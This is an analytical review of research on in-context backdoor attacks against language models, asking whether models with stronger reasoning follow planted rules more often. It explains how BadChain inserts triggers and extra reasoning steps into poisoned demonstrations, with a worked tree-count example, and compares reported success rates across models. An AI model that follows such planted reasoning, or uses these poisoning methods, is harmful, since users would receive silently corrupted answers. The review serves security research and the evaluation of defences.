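# Are language models with stronger reasoning more susceptible to in-context backdoors?

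## What is an in-context backdoor, and how is its success measured?

An in-context backdoor is a hidden rule planted in the worked examples of a language model's prompt. The model answers most questions normally, but when a question contains a particular odd token or phrase, called the trigger, it applies the planted rule and gives a different answer. The attacker does not alter the model. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, reported that models with stronger reasoning followed such rules more often, which would mean that this security weakness grows as models improve. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tested a related attack, ICLAttack, on text classification. Whether stronger models are really more susceptible depends a good deal on how "successful attack" and "stronger model" are defined, and researchers have defined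 both in several ways.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The attack exploits in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the internal numbers that training sets). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They typically put 10 to 100 solved examples, called demonstrations, before a new item. The demonstrations might be English sentences with their French translations, and GPT-3 completed the new item in the same way. Larger models tended to gain more from the demonstrations than smaller ones.

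Demonstrations that gave only a question and its answer worked poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore included the steps in the demonstrations. In one, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The demonstration shows that 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer, 11. After eight such demonstrations, the model wrote out steps for new questions too. This written reasoning before the answer is called the chain of thought. In 2022 it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models produced fluent but illogical chains.

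A model can also produce several chains for the same question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that takes the most common final answer among them. With 40 sampled chains, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

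Majority voting selects the most common answer, even if it was planted. Suppose the planted answer to a yes/no question appears in 70% of samples, independently each time. It then gets at least six out of ten votes about 85% of the time. If it appears in only 30% of samples, it gets at least six votes about 5% of the time. An attack can therefore look stronger or weaker under voting than under single answers, even with the same model and prompt.

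### The two conditions of a backdoor

The usual definition of a backdoor comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that recognised stop signs correctly unless they carried a certain sticker, in which case it classified them as speed-limit signs. They required the model to stay as accurate as the user expects on the user's own test data, and to depart from the honest answer in the way the attacker chose on inputs that carry the trigger. Recent work, such as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), keeps both requirements. Normal behaviour without the trigger matters as much as the attacker's behaviour with it. A prompt full of wrong examples that makes a model wrong about everything is not a backdoor, and its user would soon notice the errors.

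Most backdoors are inside the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), which summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, lists the training data, the weights and the network's architecture as the three main places to plant one. For language models, it adds in-context learning as another.

In a BadChain-style prompt, the attacker alters some of the demonstrations. Each altered demonstration contains a question with the trigger, the ordinary solution steps, an extra step that changes the result (for example, by multiplying it), and the changed answer. The extra step, called the backdoor reasoning step, explicitly links the trigger to the wrong answer. The unaltered demonstrations show the model how to treat a question without the trigger.

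A backdoor in a model's weights stays with the model and can survive retraining. When Gu and his co-authors retrained their American sign classifier to read Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. An in-context backdoor lasts only as long as the poisoned demonstrations stay in the prompt, and scanning the weights would not reveal it because the attack doesn't change them. In-context backdoors also make it easier to compare models, since an experimenter can in principle give the same poisoned demonstrations to any number of them, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. With trained backdoors, a difference between two models might come from how well the poisoning worked on each.

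### What the attacker must control

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can access. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and alter the user's prompt but cannot access the training data or the weights. This attacker must poison the demonstrations and insert the trigger into the user's question. The researchers suggest that the user might go to a malicious third-party prompt-writing service, or that an attacker might compromise a chatbot or a formatting tool and intercept the prompt on its way to the model. Zhao and colleagues give the attacker control of the whole deployment, so users submit questions and never see the demonstrations.

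These are strong assumptions. In *DarkMind*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that attacks of this type depend on intercepted questions, rare-word triggers or hand-made demonstrations, and they call the threat "severe yet largely theoretical". They had a reason to stress this, since they were presenting a rival attack that leaves the user's question unchanged, but the objection is hard to dismiss. An attacker who can rewrite a question in transit could often just ask for a wrong answer or tamper with the reply. A dishonest prompt service could easily supply the demonstrations, but a rare trigger is unlikely to appear in a customer's later questions by chance, so the service would also need access to each of those questions to add it.

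Published success rates measure how often a model follows the planted rule once the demonstrations and the trigger are both in place. They don't estimate how often an attacker could put them there. This limitation matters less for comparing models than for forecasting real attacks.

### ASR, ASRt and clean accuracy

BadChain-style tests report three percentages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered questions on which the planted behaviour appears. Xiang and colleagues define it loosely, but *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that includes a rerun of the attack, specifies that ASR measures how often the response contains the backdoor reasoning step. The target success rate (ASRt) is the share of triggered questions on which the final answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of questions without a trigger that the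 model answers correctly while the poisoned demonstrations are still in the prompt.

ASR and ASRt differ because the attacker's target answer usually depends on the correct answer. If the planted rule is to double the result, the model must first find the correct result. A model that miscalculates and then doubles its result counts towards ASR but not ASRt.

Suppose a model answers 100 triggered questions and adds the extra step on 90 of them, so its ASR is 90%. If it solves 60% of such problems and always does the doubling correctly, it reaches the attacker's answer on 54 questions, and its ASRt is 54%. A better model that also adds the extra step on 90 questions but solves 95% of the problems has an ASRt of about 86%. Both models follow the planted rule equally often, so the whole rise in ASRt comes from the second model's better arithmetic.

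The general relation is

ASRt = ASR × a + (1 − ASR) × b

where a is the chance of reaching the attacker's answer when the extra step appears, and b is the chance of landing on that answer without it. In the invented case b is zero, and a equals the model's accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues report a similar case. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama2 and GPT-4 had the same attack success rate with one choice of trigger and a single answer per question.

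| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | ASR × clean accuracy | ASRt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weaker model | 90% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Invented better model | 90% | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama2 on MATH | 82.4% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 on MATH | 82.4% | 70.2% | 57.8% | 47.1% |

GPT-4's ASRt is more than nine times Llama2's, although the extra step appeared equally often in both. Both figures are lower than the simple product. The models may have made mistakes in the extra operation, or the step may have appeared more often on problems they could not solve. Clean accuracy is therefore only a rough estimate of a.

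On yes/no questions b can be large, because the attacker's goal is to invert the correct answer and every ordinary mistake counts as a success. Xiang and colleagues also tried demonstrations with a trigger and a flipped answer but no extra step. With these, GPT-3.5 had an ASR of 0% and an ASRt of 31.9% on the yes/no set StrategyQA. Its clean accuracy was 62.4%, so ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the ASRt.

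Outside this family of tests, "ASR" is defined differently. Zhao and colleagues define it as the share of test samples from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested poisoned demonstrations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, defines it as accuracy on a triggered test set. Both definitions count final labels, so they are closer to ASRt than to BadChain's ASR. But the target is one fixed label, which the model can reach without solving anything, so skill inflates the score much less.

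The bigger problem with fixed labels is that a model can output the target label by chance. Li and colleagues tested a Llama-2 7B with no backdoor on a sentiment task and measured an "attack success rate" of 53.7% on triggered inputs. For several attacks, they report rates with and without the trigger, and the difference between the two is more informative than either rate alone.

Clean accuracy checks the other half of the definition, and it also needs a baseline. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-4 scored 71.5% on MATH, so the poisoned prompt lowered its accuracy only slightly. Llama2 scored 33.6% with ordinary demonstrations and 19.3% with poisoned ones, so the attack on MATH was partly a working backdoor and partly general damage to the model's accuracy. To tell whether Llama2 applied the rule to questions without a trigger or merely became confused, one would need to know how often the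 extra step appears on clean questions.

Some published figures for clean accuracy may not measure it. In *BackdoorLLM*, the accuracy of Llama-3 70B on GSM8K drops from 88.5% to 0.9% under the BadChain attack, which would be a complete failure of the second condition if the questions were clean. But on StrategyQA, the accuracy under attack and the ASRt add up to between 99.6% and 100% for each of the five models in the table, as expected if both were measured on the same triggered questions, where an answer is either right or inverted. The accuracy figures under attack are therefore probably for questions with the trigger, so we can't tell from them whether ordinary answers stayed normal.

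### Inverse scaling, and what "stronger" means

Most abilities improve as language models grow, but some show inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, define this as performance on a task getting worse while loss on the original training objective (the model's error in predicting text) gets better. They ran a public contest for examples, received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Two of the winning tasks used demonstrations that were correct but misleading. In one, the model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. The good bets in the demonstrations win and the bad ones lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins, so a model that has learned to judge by the outcome answers incorrectly.

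An in-context backdoor is a pattern that someone deliberately plants in the demonstrations and that the user does not want the model to learn. If the attack success rate (ASR) rises with scale, that is inverse scaling in the sense that resistance to the planted rule gets worse.

Such trends do not always last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven prize tasks recovered once the models were large enough, so a trend across a few models is weak evidence about the next one. But inverse scaling has not disappeared. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and the same pattern appears within the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

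In this debate "stronger" can mean three different things.

The simplest measure is model size, the number of parameters. McKenzie and colleagues use a related measure, training compute, which grows with both parameters and data. They warn that comparing model families by compute can mislead, because families differ in how much data they use for a given size. Comparing small and large models from one family is safer.

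Another measure of reasoning strength is accuracy on benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues use this measure when they call GPT-4 the strongest of their models, whereas Li and colleagues treat size and clean accuracy together as signs of one underlying capability. Larger models are often more accurate, but not always. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama-3 8B solved 51.9% of GSM8K without an attack, and the much larger Llama-2 70B solved 50.0%. Self-consistency also raises accuracy without changing the model.

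The most recent meaning of "stronger reasoning" is training for long reasoning. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 learn to write long chains of thought before they answer, whether or not the prompt contains demonstrations. The length of a model's reasoning on a given occasion is a separate variable. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea of inverse scaling to this length, using tasks built so that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer.

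A finding about one of these cannot be applied to the others without further evidence. Accuracy needs particular care because it is already part of ASRt. If a study ranks models by accuracy and scores the attack by ASRt, the scores will tend to rise with accuracy even when every model follows the planted rule equally often.

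## What did BadChain and ICLAttack find?

BadChain and ICLAttack both date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. For BadChain, Xiang and colleagues used mid-2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM2, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama2. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* listed January 2025 as the retirement date for that version of GPT-3.5 on Azure. ICLAttack used open models such as OPT and Falcon. The claim that susceptibility grows with reasoning ability began with the BadChain results.

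### How BadChain poisons a demonstration

One demonstration in the GPT-4 prompt asks how many trees workers planted in a grove that went from 15 trees to 21. The ordinary solution subtracts 15 from 21 and answers 6. The poisoned version adds an irrelevant phrase after the question. Its solution still reaches 6, but an extra step then repeats the phrase and multiplies 6 by 2.1, giving a final answer of 12.6. Four of the prompt's eight demonstrations have this extra step, and the other four are ordinary.

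A person who read that the workers had planted 12.6 trees would probably notice the error. But Xiang and colleagues argue that often nobody will check the answer, because the problem is too hard for the user, the output goes to another program, or there are too many outputs to read.

BadChain tested its attack on six tasks. Three consist of math word problems: GSM8K, the easier algebra questions from MATH, and ASDiv. For these, the planted rule multiplies the answer by 2.1. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, the rule moves the answer one letter along, so C becomes D. On StrategyQA, it swaps yes and no. In Letter, the model must join the final letters of several words, and the rule reverses the result.

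The researchers tested each model on each task with standard chain-of-thought prompting and with self-consistency over ten outputs. They used two types of trigger. One was a short non-word string, the same for every model, and the other was a phrase they got by asking a language model for something rare and irrelevant. Four models, six tasks, two prompting strategies and two trigger types give 96 results.

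The BadChain paper also tests two versions of an older attack, from *DecodingTrust*, whose demonstrations contain the trigger and a wrong answer but no extra step. The older attack's ASR was never above 18.3%, or above 7.7% if GPT-4 on the Letter task is excluded. ASR is a little unfair to this attack, since a model that has seen no extra step has none to reproduce, but the attack also did much worse than BadChain on ASRt. On GSM8K, with the non-word trigger and a single output per question, GPT-4 gave the attacker's exact answer 89.0% of the time under BadChain and at most 4.8% of the time under the older attack. The extra step clearly accounts for much of BadChain's success, and GPT-4 could usually explain the step's link to the trigger when asked.

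### The trend, recalculated

Averaged over all tasks, strategies and triggers, the ASR was 76.6% for Llama2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the most accurate of the four without an attack, at 88.4%. Xiang and colleagues concluded that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. The abstract of their earlier workshop version describes the same four models and six tasks but does not mention this trend, so they may have noticed it in the results rather than set out to test it.

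The paper gives an average accuracy only for GPT-4, but the other averages can be calculated from its individual results. The table below lists the models in order of accuracy. The mean ASRs in the second column are the paper's own averages, and the other figures are new calculations.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Mean ASR | ASR, non-word trigger | ASR, phrase trigger | ASR without Letter task | Mean ASRt |
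|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 58% | 76.6% | 71% | 81% | 84% | 38% |
| PaLM2 | 66% | 87.1% | 92% | 82% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85.1% | 83% | 87% | 84% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 97.0% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 83% |

Ranking the four models by mean ASR gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that PaLM2 and GPT-3.5 are swapped, by two points. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four fit the claim at least this well: the perfect order and the three with one neighbouring pair swapped. If ASR were unrelated to accuracy, a fit this good would still occur one time in six.

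The ranking of the three models below GPT-4 also depends on which tasks are averaged. Llama2's average is low largely because of the Letter task, where its ASR was only 37%, compared with 67% for PaLM2, 91% for GPT-3.5 and 94% for GPT-4. Without that task, Llama2 and GPT-3.5 tie at about 84%, even though GPT-3.5 is much better at reasoning. Leaving out MATH instead puts all four models in the expected order, though GPT-3.5 then leads PaLM2 by less than one point. On MATH, the claim fails badly for GPT-3.5 and Llama2. GPT-3.5 solved 67% of the problems without an attack and Llama2 solved 36%, but GPT-3.5 had the lowest ASR of the four models, 72%, while Llama2's was 86%.

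The evidence for GPT-4's lead is much stronger. It had the highest average ASR on five of the six tasks, and on StrategyQA it trailed PaLM2 by a fraction of a point, with both near 100%. It also ranked first with either type of trigger. The data therefore better support the claim that GPT-4 was the most susceptible of these four models than the claim that susceptibility rises steadily with reasoning ability. GPT-4 also differed from the others in size, training data and fine-tuning, any of which could explain its higher susceptibility.

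ASRt, unlike ASR, follows accuracy perfectly, but that is weak support for the claim because accuracy is already part of ASRt. On MATH, with the phrase trigger and a single output, Llama2 added the extra step to 89.1% of the triggered questions (ASR) but reached the attacker's answer on only 6.7% (ASRt). GPT-4 added the step to 95.3% and reached the attacker's answer on 47.7%. GPT-4 looks about seven times as susceptible as Llama2 by ASRt, but it followed the planted rule only about six percentage points more often.

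### What else differed between the models

Xiang and colleagues wanted to show that the attack works, so they adjusted it to each model. This is a sensible way to find out how bad an attack can be, but it makes the models harder to compare.

The phrase triggers differed between models. Llama2 and PaLM2 each generated their own, while both GPT models received phrases generated by GPT-3.5. PaLM2's phrases were often ordinary, and one just named a year. PaLM2 is the only model whose average ASR was lower with phrases than with the non-word trigger, and this drop puts the phrase results in the order that the claim predicts. With the non-word trigger, which was the same for all four models, PaLM2's average ASR was nine points higher than GPT-3.5's.

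The share of poisoned demonstrations also varied between models. Across both triggers and all six tasks, 79% of GPT-3.5's demonstrations were poisoned, compared with 68% of Llama2's, 63% of PaLM2's and 57% of GPT-4's. In the researchers' tests on GPT-4, a larger share generally raised the ASR. GPT-4 had the highest ASR despite having the smallest share, which favours the claim because equal shares might have widened its lead. The comparison among the other models is less clear. With the non-word trigger, all eight of GPT-3.5's demonstrations on each of the three mathematical tasks were poisoned, so its prompt contained no example of how to treat a question without the trigger.

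To save computing, the researchers tested Llama2 on fewer questions than the other models, using random samples of about 10% of the questions in most tasks and 20% in MATH, or 100 to 229 questions per task. Sampling error on a single result is typically around seven or eight percentage points in either direction. Much of this error cancels out across the six tasks, leaving an uncertainty of roughly three points in Llama2's overall average. The small samples therefore can't explain why Llama2 is 20 points behind GPT-4, but they do make its result on any one task imprecise.

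### Self-consistency

The second argument for the trend compares prompting strategies within the same model. Self-consistency makes models more accurate, and Xiang and colleagues report that ASR with self-consistency was at least as high as with standard prompting in 41 of 48 comparisons. In their conference slides, they say more generally that more effective chain-of-thought strategies are more vulnerable.

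A recount of the published results gives 42 comparisons rather than 41, with 35 increases and seven ties. Self-consistency raised the average ASR from about 83% to 92% for PaLM2, from 82% to 88% for GPT-3.5, and from 96% to 98% for GPT-4, which had little room to rise. For Llama2, the ASR rose in only two of 12 comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in six. Self-consistency voting did not make Llama2, the weakest reasoner, more susceptible overall. This could mean that the effect needs some reasoning ability, or only that Llama2's ten outputs were too similar for a vote to change much. The sampling settings did restrict Llama2 to more probable words than the GPT models.

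Even where the ASR rose, the cause may be the vote, which amplifies any common answer, whether or not an attacker planted it. The comparison may also mix different sets of questions. On the Letter task, the self-consistency results for all four models are whole percentages, as expected if each came from 100 questions, whereas the standard results for the larger models come from 1,000.

### ICLAttack on text classification

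Zhao and colleagues tested ICLAttack on many more models, from 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters, including several from the same family. This makes ICLAttack a better test than BadChain of whether model size matters, although its task is much simpler. The model only has to label a text, such as marking a film review as positive or negative.

ICLAttack's poisoned demonstrations are unusual because they all have correct labels. For example, an attacker who wants the model to classify reviews as negative adds the same neutral sentence to several reviews that really are negative and leaves their labels unchanged. In the prompt, that sentence then appears only next to negative labels. When a favourable review contains the sentence, the model tends to classify it as negative.

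In the other version of the attack, the trigger is the format of the prompt. A demonstration normally joins the review to its label with a few fixed words. The attacker changes those words in some of the negative demonstrations and uses the new wording for the user's review, without changing the review itself. Every review put into the altered format carries the trigger, so the attacker decides when the backdoor is active, regardless of the review's content.

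Both versions worked on nearly every model. In a control test with ordinary demonstrations, the trigger sentence alone produced the attacker's label in only 1% to 3% of cases on the three smallest OPT models, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the attacks' success. The next table gives the results for two model families on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | ASR, poisoned examples | ASR, poisoned format |
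|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 82.9% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Falcon 40B | 89.5% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Falcon 180B | 93.0% | 86.6% | 80.8% |
| OPT 1.3B | 88.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| OPT 2.7B | 90.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 91.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| OPT 13B | 92.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| OPT 30B | 94.5% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| OPT 66B | 92.9% | 98.2% | 81.9% |

Susceptibility does not rise with size here. Larger Falcon models are more accurate and less susceptible to both versions of the attack. In the OPT family, susceptibility goes up and down with size. With poisoned examples, its ASR drops to 85.2% at 30 billion parameters and rises back to 98.2% at 66 billion. Zhao and colleagues reasonably describe the ASR as consistently high across sizes and do not claim a trend in either direction.

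Many of these rates are so close to 100% that an increase would be hard to see. The researchers also tried a subtler trigger on OPT, a particular sentence structure instead of an added sentence, which left more room for an increase. With this trigger, the ASR fell with each increase in model size, from 85.2% at 1.3 billion parameters to 51.1% at 30 billion. But on OLID, a set of posts that the model labels as offensive or not, Falcon's ASR with poisoned examples rose from 89.5% at 7 billion parameters to 96.2% at 40 billion.

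These results don't refute BadChain's claim about reasoning, because ICLAttack cannot test it. BadChain inserts a step into a written chain of reasoning and relies on the model to carry it out. In ICLAttack, the model writes no chain and outputs the most probable of a few candidate labels, so a model that is better at multi-step problems can't use that ability to follow the planted rule or to notice that something is wrong with it. Accuracy on SST-2 doesn't measure multi-step reasoning either. ICLAttack does show that larger models are not always more susceptible to in-context backdoors. Zhao and colleagues also report an ASR of 92.7% for GPT-4 on a summarisation task, but they changed the labels and added biased instructions there, so that figure does not extend the comparison across model sizes.

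### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in DecodingTrust

*DecodingTrust* (2023) does find a higher attack success rate in the stronger model on a classification task. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sixteen demonstrations from SST-2, with the trigger in some or all of them. They relabeled any negative review containing the trigger as positive, which ICLAttack does not do. They tried four kinds of trigger (an odd word, an added sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical style) in three arrangements of demonstrations.

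GPT-4 had the higher ASR in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, the ASR was 17% for GPT-3.5 and 11% for GPT-4. Across all 12, it averaged 49% for GPT-4 and 22% for GPT-3.5. The gap was widest when all sixteen reviews were negative and eight of them contained the trigger and were falsely labelled positive. In that setup, with an added sentence as the trigger, the ASR was 97% for GPT-4 and 22% for GPT-3.5.

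GPT-4 was also better at distinguishing questions with the odd word from those without it. When all sixteen demonstrations contained the odd word and a positive label, its clean accuracy was still 94%, while GPT-3.5's fell to 76%. In a further test, adding an instruction that named the trigger and the label to give raised GPT-4's ASR from 11% to 100%, but GPT-3.5's only from 17% to 35%.

The target label is fixed in these tests, so GPT-4's better problem-solving cannot explain the difference, as it can with ASRt. But the tests compare only two models, the same two that produce much of the trend in BadChain. The two papers also share some authors.

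The appendix to *DecodingTrust* adds six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and they do not fit a simple trend. Subtracting their robustness scores from 100% gives an average ASR of 99% for Alpaca and 94% for Falcon, both far above GPT-4, and between 18% and 44% for the other four. Some of the high rates may not reflect backdoors, since a model that called every review positive would score 100%, and the appendix gives no clean accuracy that would rule this out.

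## Does the trend hold in later tests and in reasoning models?

Since 2024, several groups have rerun the BadChain attack on newer models, most of them open. Their results give some evidence that larger models in recent families follow planted rules more often, but much less evidence that training a model to reason makes it more susceptible. Most of these groups ran the attack only to test a defence, so few of them carefully controlled the comparison between models.

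### Larger models from the same family

Li and colleagues tested the effect of model size most directly. They ran BadChain with the non-word trigger on three Llama-2 models and two Llama-3 models. Every model received the same share of poisoned demonstrations and was tested on the full datasets instead of samples. They reported a "clear positive correlation" between size and vulnerability, and described weaker models as "too naive" to attack effectively. The table shows their ASR for each task. The averages in the last three rows were calculated for this report.

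| Task | Poisoned demonstrations | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 of 8 | 82.5% | 81.1% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| MATH | 6 of 8 | 39.0% | 15.9% | 45.4% | 27.0% | 38.9% |
| ASDiv | 5 of 8 | 0.9% | 10.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| CSQA | 4 of 7 | 21.9% | 88.7% | 12.9% | 68.6% | 98.9% |
| StrategyQA | 5 of 6 | 95.0% | 77.3% | 57.3% | 83.8% | 96.4% |
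| Letter | 2 of 4 | 14.3% | 26.2% | 8.8% | 52.9% | 22.7% |
| Mean ASR | | 42% | 50% | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Mean ASRt | | 13% | 22% | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Mean accuracy without attack | | 39% | 42% | 54% | 53% | 75% |

The Llama-3 results fit the claim well, since the 70B model had a higher ASR than the 8B model on every task except Letter. The Llama-2 results do not, since the 7B and 70B models had the same mean ASR even though the larger one was much more accurate. Among the Llama-2 models, ASR rose with each increase in size only on ASDiv, and it fell with each increase on StrategyQA. Llama-3 8B followed the planted rule 14 percentage points more often than Llama-2 70B, although the two were about equally accurate.

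Mean ASRt, which already includes accuracy, looks more like a trend than mean ASR does. Llama-3 70B's mean ASRt is nearly four times Llama-2 7B's, while its mean ASR is only one and a half times as high.

Rounding may have hidden part of a real trend. To save memory, Li and colleagues ran the two 70B models with their weights rounded to 4 bits, and the smaller models at higher precision. They suggest that this explains why their rates were "slightly lower" than the original ones, but Llama-2 70B's average ASR with the non-word trigger fell from about 71% in the original study to 42% here. If rounding caused much of that drop, the 70B models would have scored higher at full precision, but nobody has shown that it did. The drop is also larger than most of the differences between models in the table, even though both studies tested nominally the same model under the same attack.

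### When every demonstration is poisoned

Li and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on GSM8K, where the attack success rate is high for every model and highest for the 70B model in each family. GSM8K is also the only task where they poisoned every demonstration, adding the trigger to the question and a final step to the solution that multiplies the result by 2.1.

A model could learn from such a prompt to multiply by 2.1 only when the trigger appears, which is a backdoor, or to end every solution in the prompt by multiplying by 2.1. Both rules produce an ASR of 100% on triggered questions. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the poisoned demonstrations in the prompt and ask questions without the trigger. A model that had learned the backdoor would answer these normally, while one that had learned to always multiply would get nearly all of them wrong.

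The accuracy figures that Li and colleagues report under attack almost certainly come from triggered questions, which would mean they don't provide this check. The StrategyQA results suggested this, and the results on other tasks do too. Llama-3 70B normally solves 69.0% of MATH. Under attack it gave the right answer to 40.0% of the questions and the attacker's answer to 25.3%, a total of 65.3%. On ASDiv it normally solves 89.4%, and the two figures under attack add up to 86.4%. These totals are to be expected if the model solved about as many problems as usual and then applied the planted rule to some of its correct results. If accuracy had been measured on clean questions, the totals would have no reason to be close to its normal accuracy.

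The GSM8K figures therefore show that larger models copied the format of the demonstrations slightly more faithfully, not that they were more sensitive to the trigger. Results on ASDiv suggest that this copying explains much of the high ASR on GSM8K. Both datasets contain school-level word problems and both attacks used the same multiplication, but three of the eight ASDiv demonstrations were ordinary, and Llama-3 70B's ASR was 22.9%, compared with 99.2% on GSM8K. Without GSM8K, the mean ASRs in order of model size are 34%, 44% and 32% for Llama-2, and 47% and 56% for Llama-3.

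### A clearer rise in newer models

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that model size has an effect, though it was not designed to test this. It proposes a way to detect planted reasoning from the probabilities a model gives to its own words. To test the method, the researchers ran BadChain 500 times for each model and task, on two Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

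| Model | GSM8K | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69.6% | 70.2% | 29.0% | 86.0% | 41.8% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 72.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.8% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 92.8% | 63.2% | 73% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.0% | 92.4% | 57.2% | 97.0% | 89.2% | 81% |

The larger model had the higher rate in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Qwen3 on CSQA, where the larger model's rate was 38 points lower. Since the researchers had no stake in the trend, this is fairly good support for it, with two reservations. The two Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size. Park and colleagues also say the attack is meant to produce both the planted reasoning and the attacker's final answer. If their success rate requires both, it is closer to ASRt, and the larger models' better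 arithmetic would explain some of the rise.

Only comparisons within one laboratory are much use for judging the effect of model size. On ASDiv, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 5.0% for Llama-3 8B, while Park and colleagues measured 70.2% for a model of the same name with the same multiplication rule. Differences in prompt layout, sampling settings or scoring could explain the gap.

The effect of model size depends on the kind of backdoor. Li and colleagues also tested BadEdit, an attack that plants the backdoor by changing a few of the model's weights, and found it less effective in larger models. On SST-2 film reviews, with no demonstrations in the prompt, BadEdit produced the attacker's label on 99.5% of triggered inputs in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), 88.6% in Llama-2 7B and 60.7% in Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 also gave that label to 48.1% of inputs without the trigger, so the trigger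 had little effect.

Li and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more parameters doing overlapping work, so changing a few of them has less effect. Another possible explanation is the choice of layers to edit, which Li and colleagues kept from the original BadEdit work on GPT-2. The result shows that "larger models are more vulnerable to backdoors" is too broad, but because it concerns attacks on weights, it is not evidence against the claim about poisoned demonstrations.

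### Training a model to reason

A model can be stronger without being larger. In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared three models with 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3.1 Instruct, an ordinary chat model; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long reasoning of its much larger R1; and Qwen3 8B. The researchers mostly copied the set-up of Li and colleagues, but they poisoned only four of the eight GSM8K demonstrations because they thought a prompt with no normal example was too extreme.

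| Model | Mean accuracy without attack | ASR, Letter | ASR, CSQA | ASR, GSM8K | ASR, StrategyQA | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | 66% | 44.7% | 37.2% | 83.8% | 68.5% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 69% | 47.3% | 27.7% | 29.4% | 38.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 78.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% | 90.2% | 75% |

Xue and colleagues compare the two reasoning models and conclude that "intelligent" ones are easier to manipulate. Qwen3 had both higher accuracy and a higher ASR on all four tasks. But the two models come from different companies and were trained on different data, so many things besides intelligence could explain the difference in ASR.

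The comparison between the two Llama models is more informative, because both are built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base. The one trained on long reasoning had a much lower ASR on three of the four tasks and a slightly higher one on Letter. On GSM8K, where the two models were about equally accurate, its ASR was 54 points lower. Xue and colleagues later say that instruction-tuned models are "slightly" more vulnerable than reasoning models on most datasets. This fits poorly with their main interpretation and understates the gap in their own table.

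It is unclear how much the models reasoned at length in these tests. Xue and colleagues did not adjust their setup for each model's thinking mode, and the generation settings they list allow at most 1,024 new tokens (roughly 750 words), which is short for a reasoning model. The results compare models trained to reason, but may provide little evidence about what happens when such a model reasons at length.

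Xue and colleagues also trained two reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for correct answers and proper formatting. The ASR rose after this training in six of the eight cases (two models on four tasks), even though following the planted rule gives a wrong answer. The largest increase was in the distilled model on StrategyQA, from 38.5% to 54.3%.

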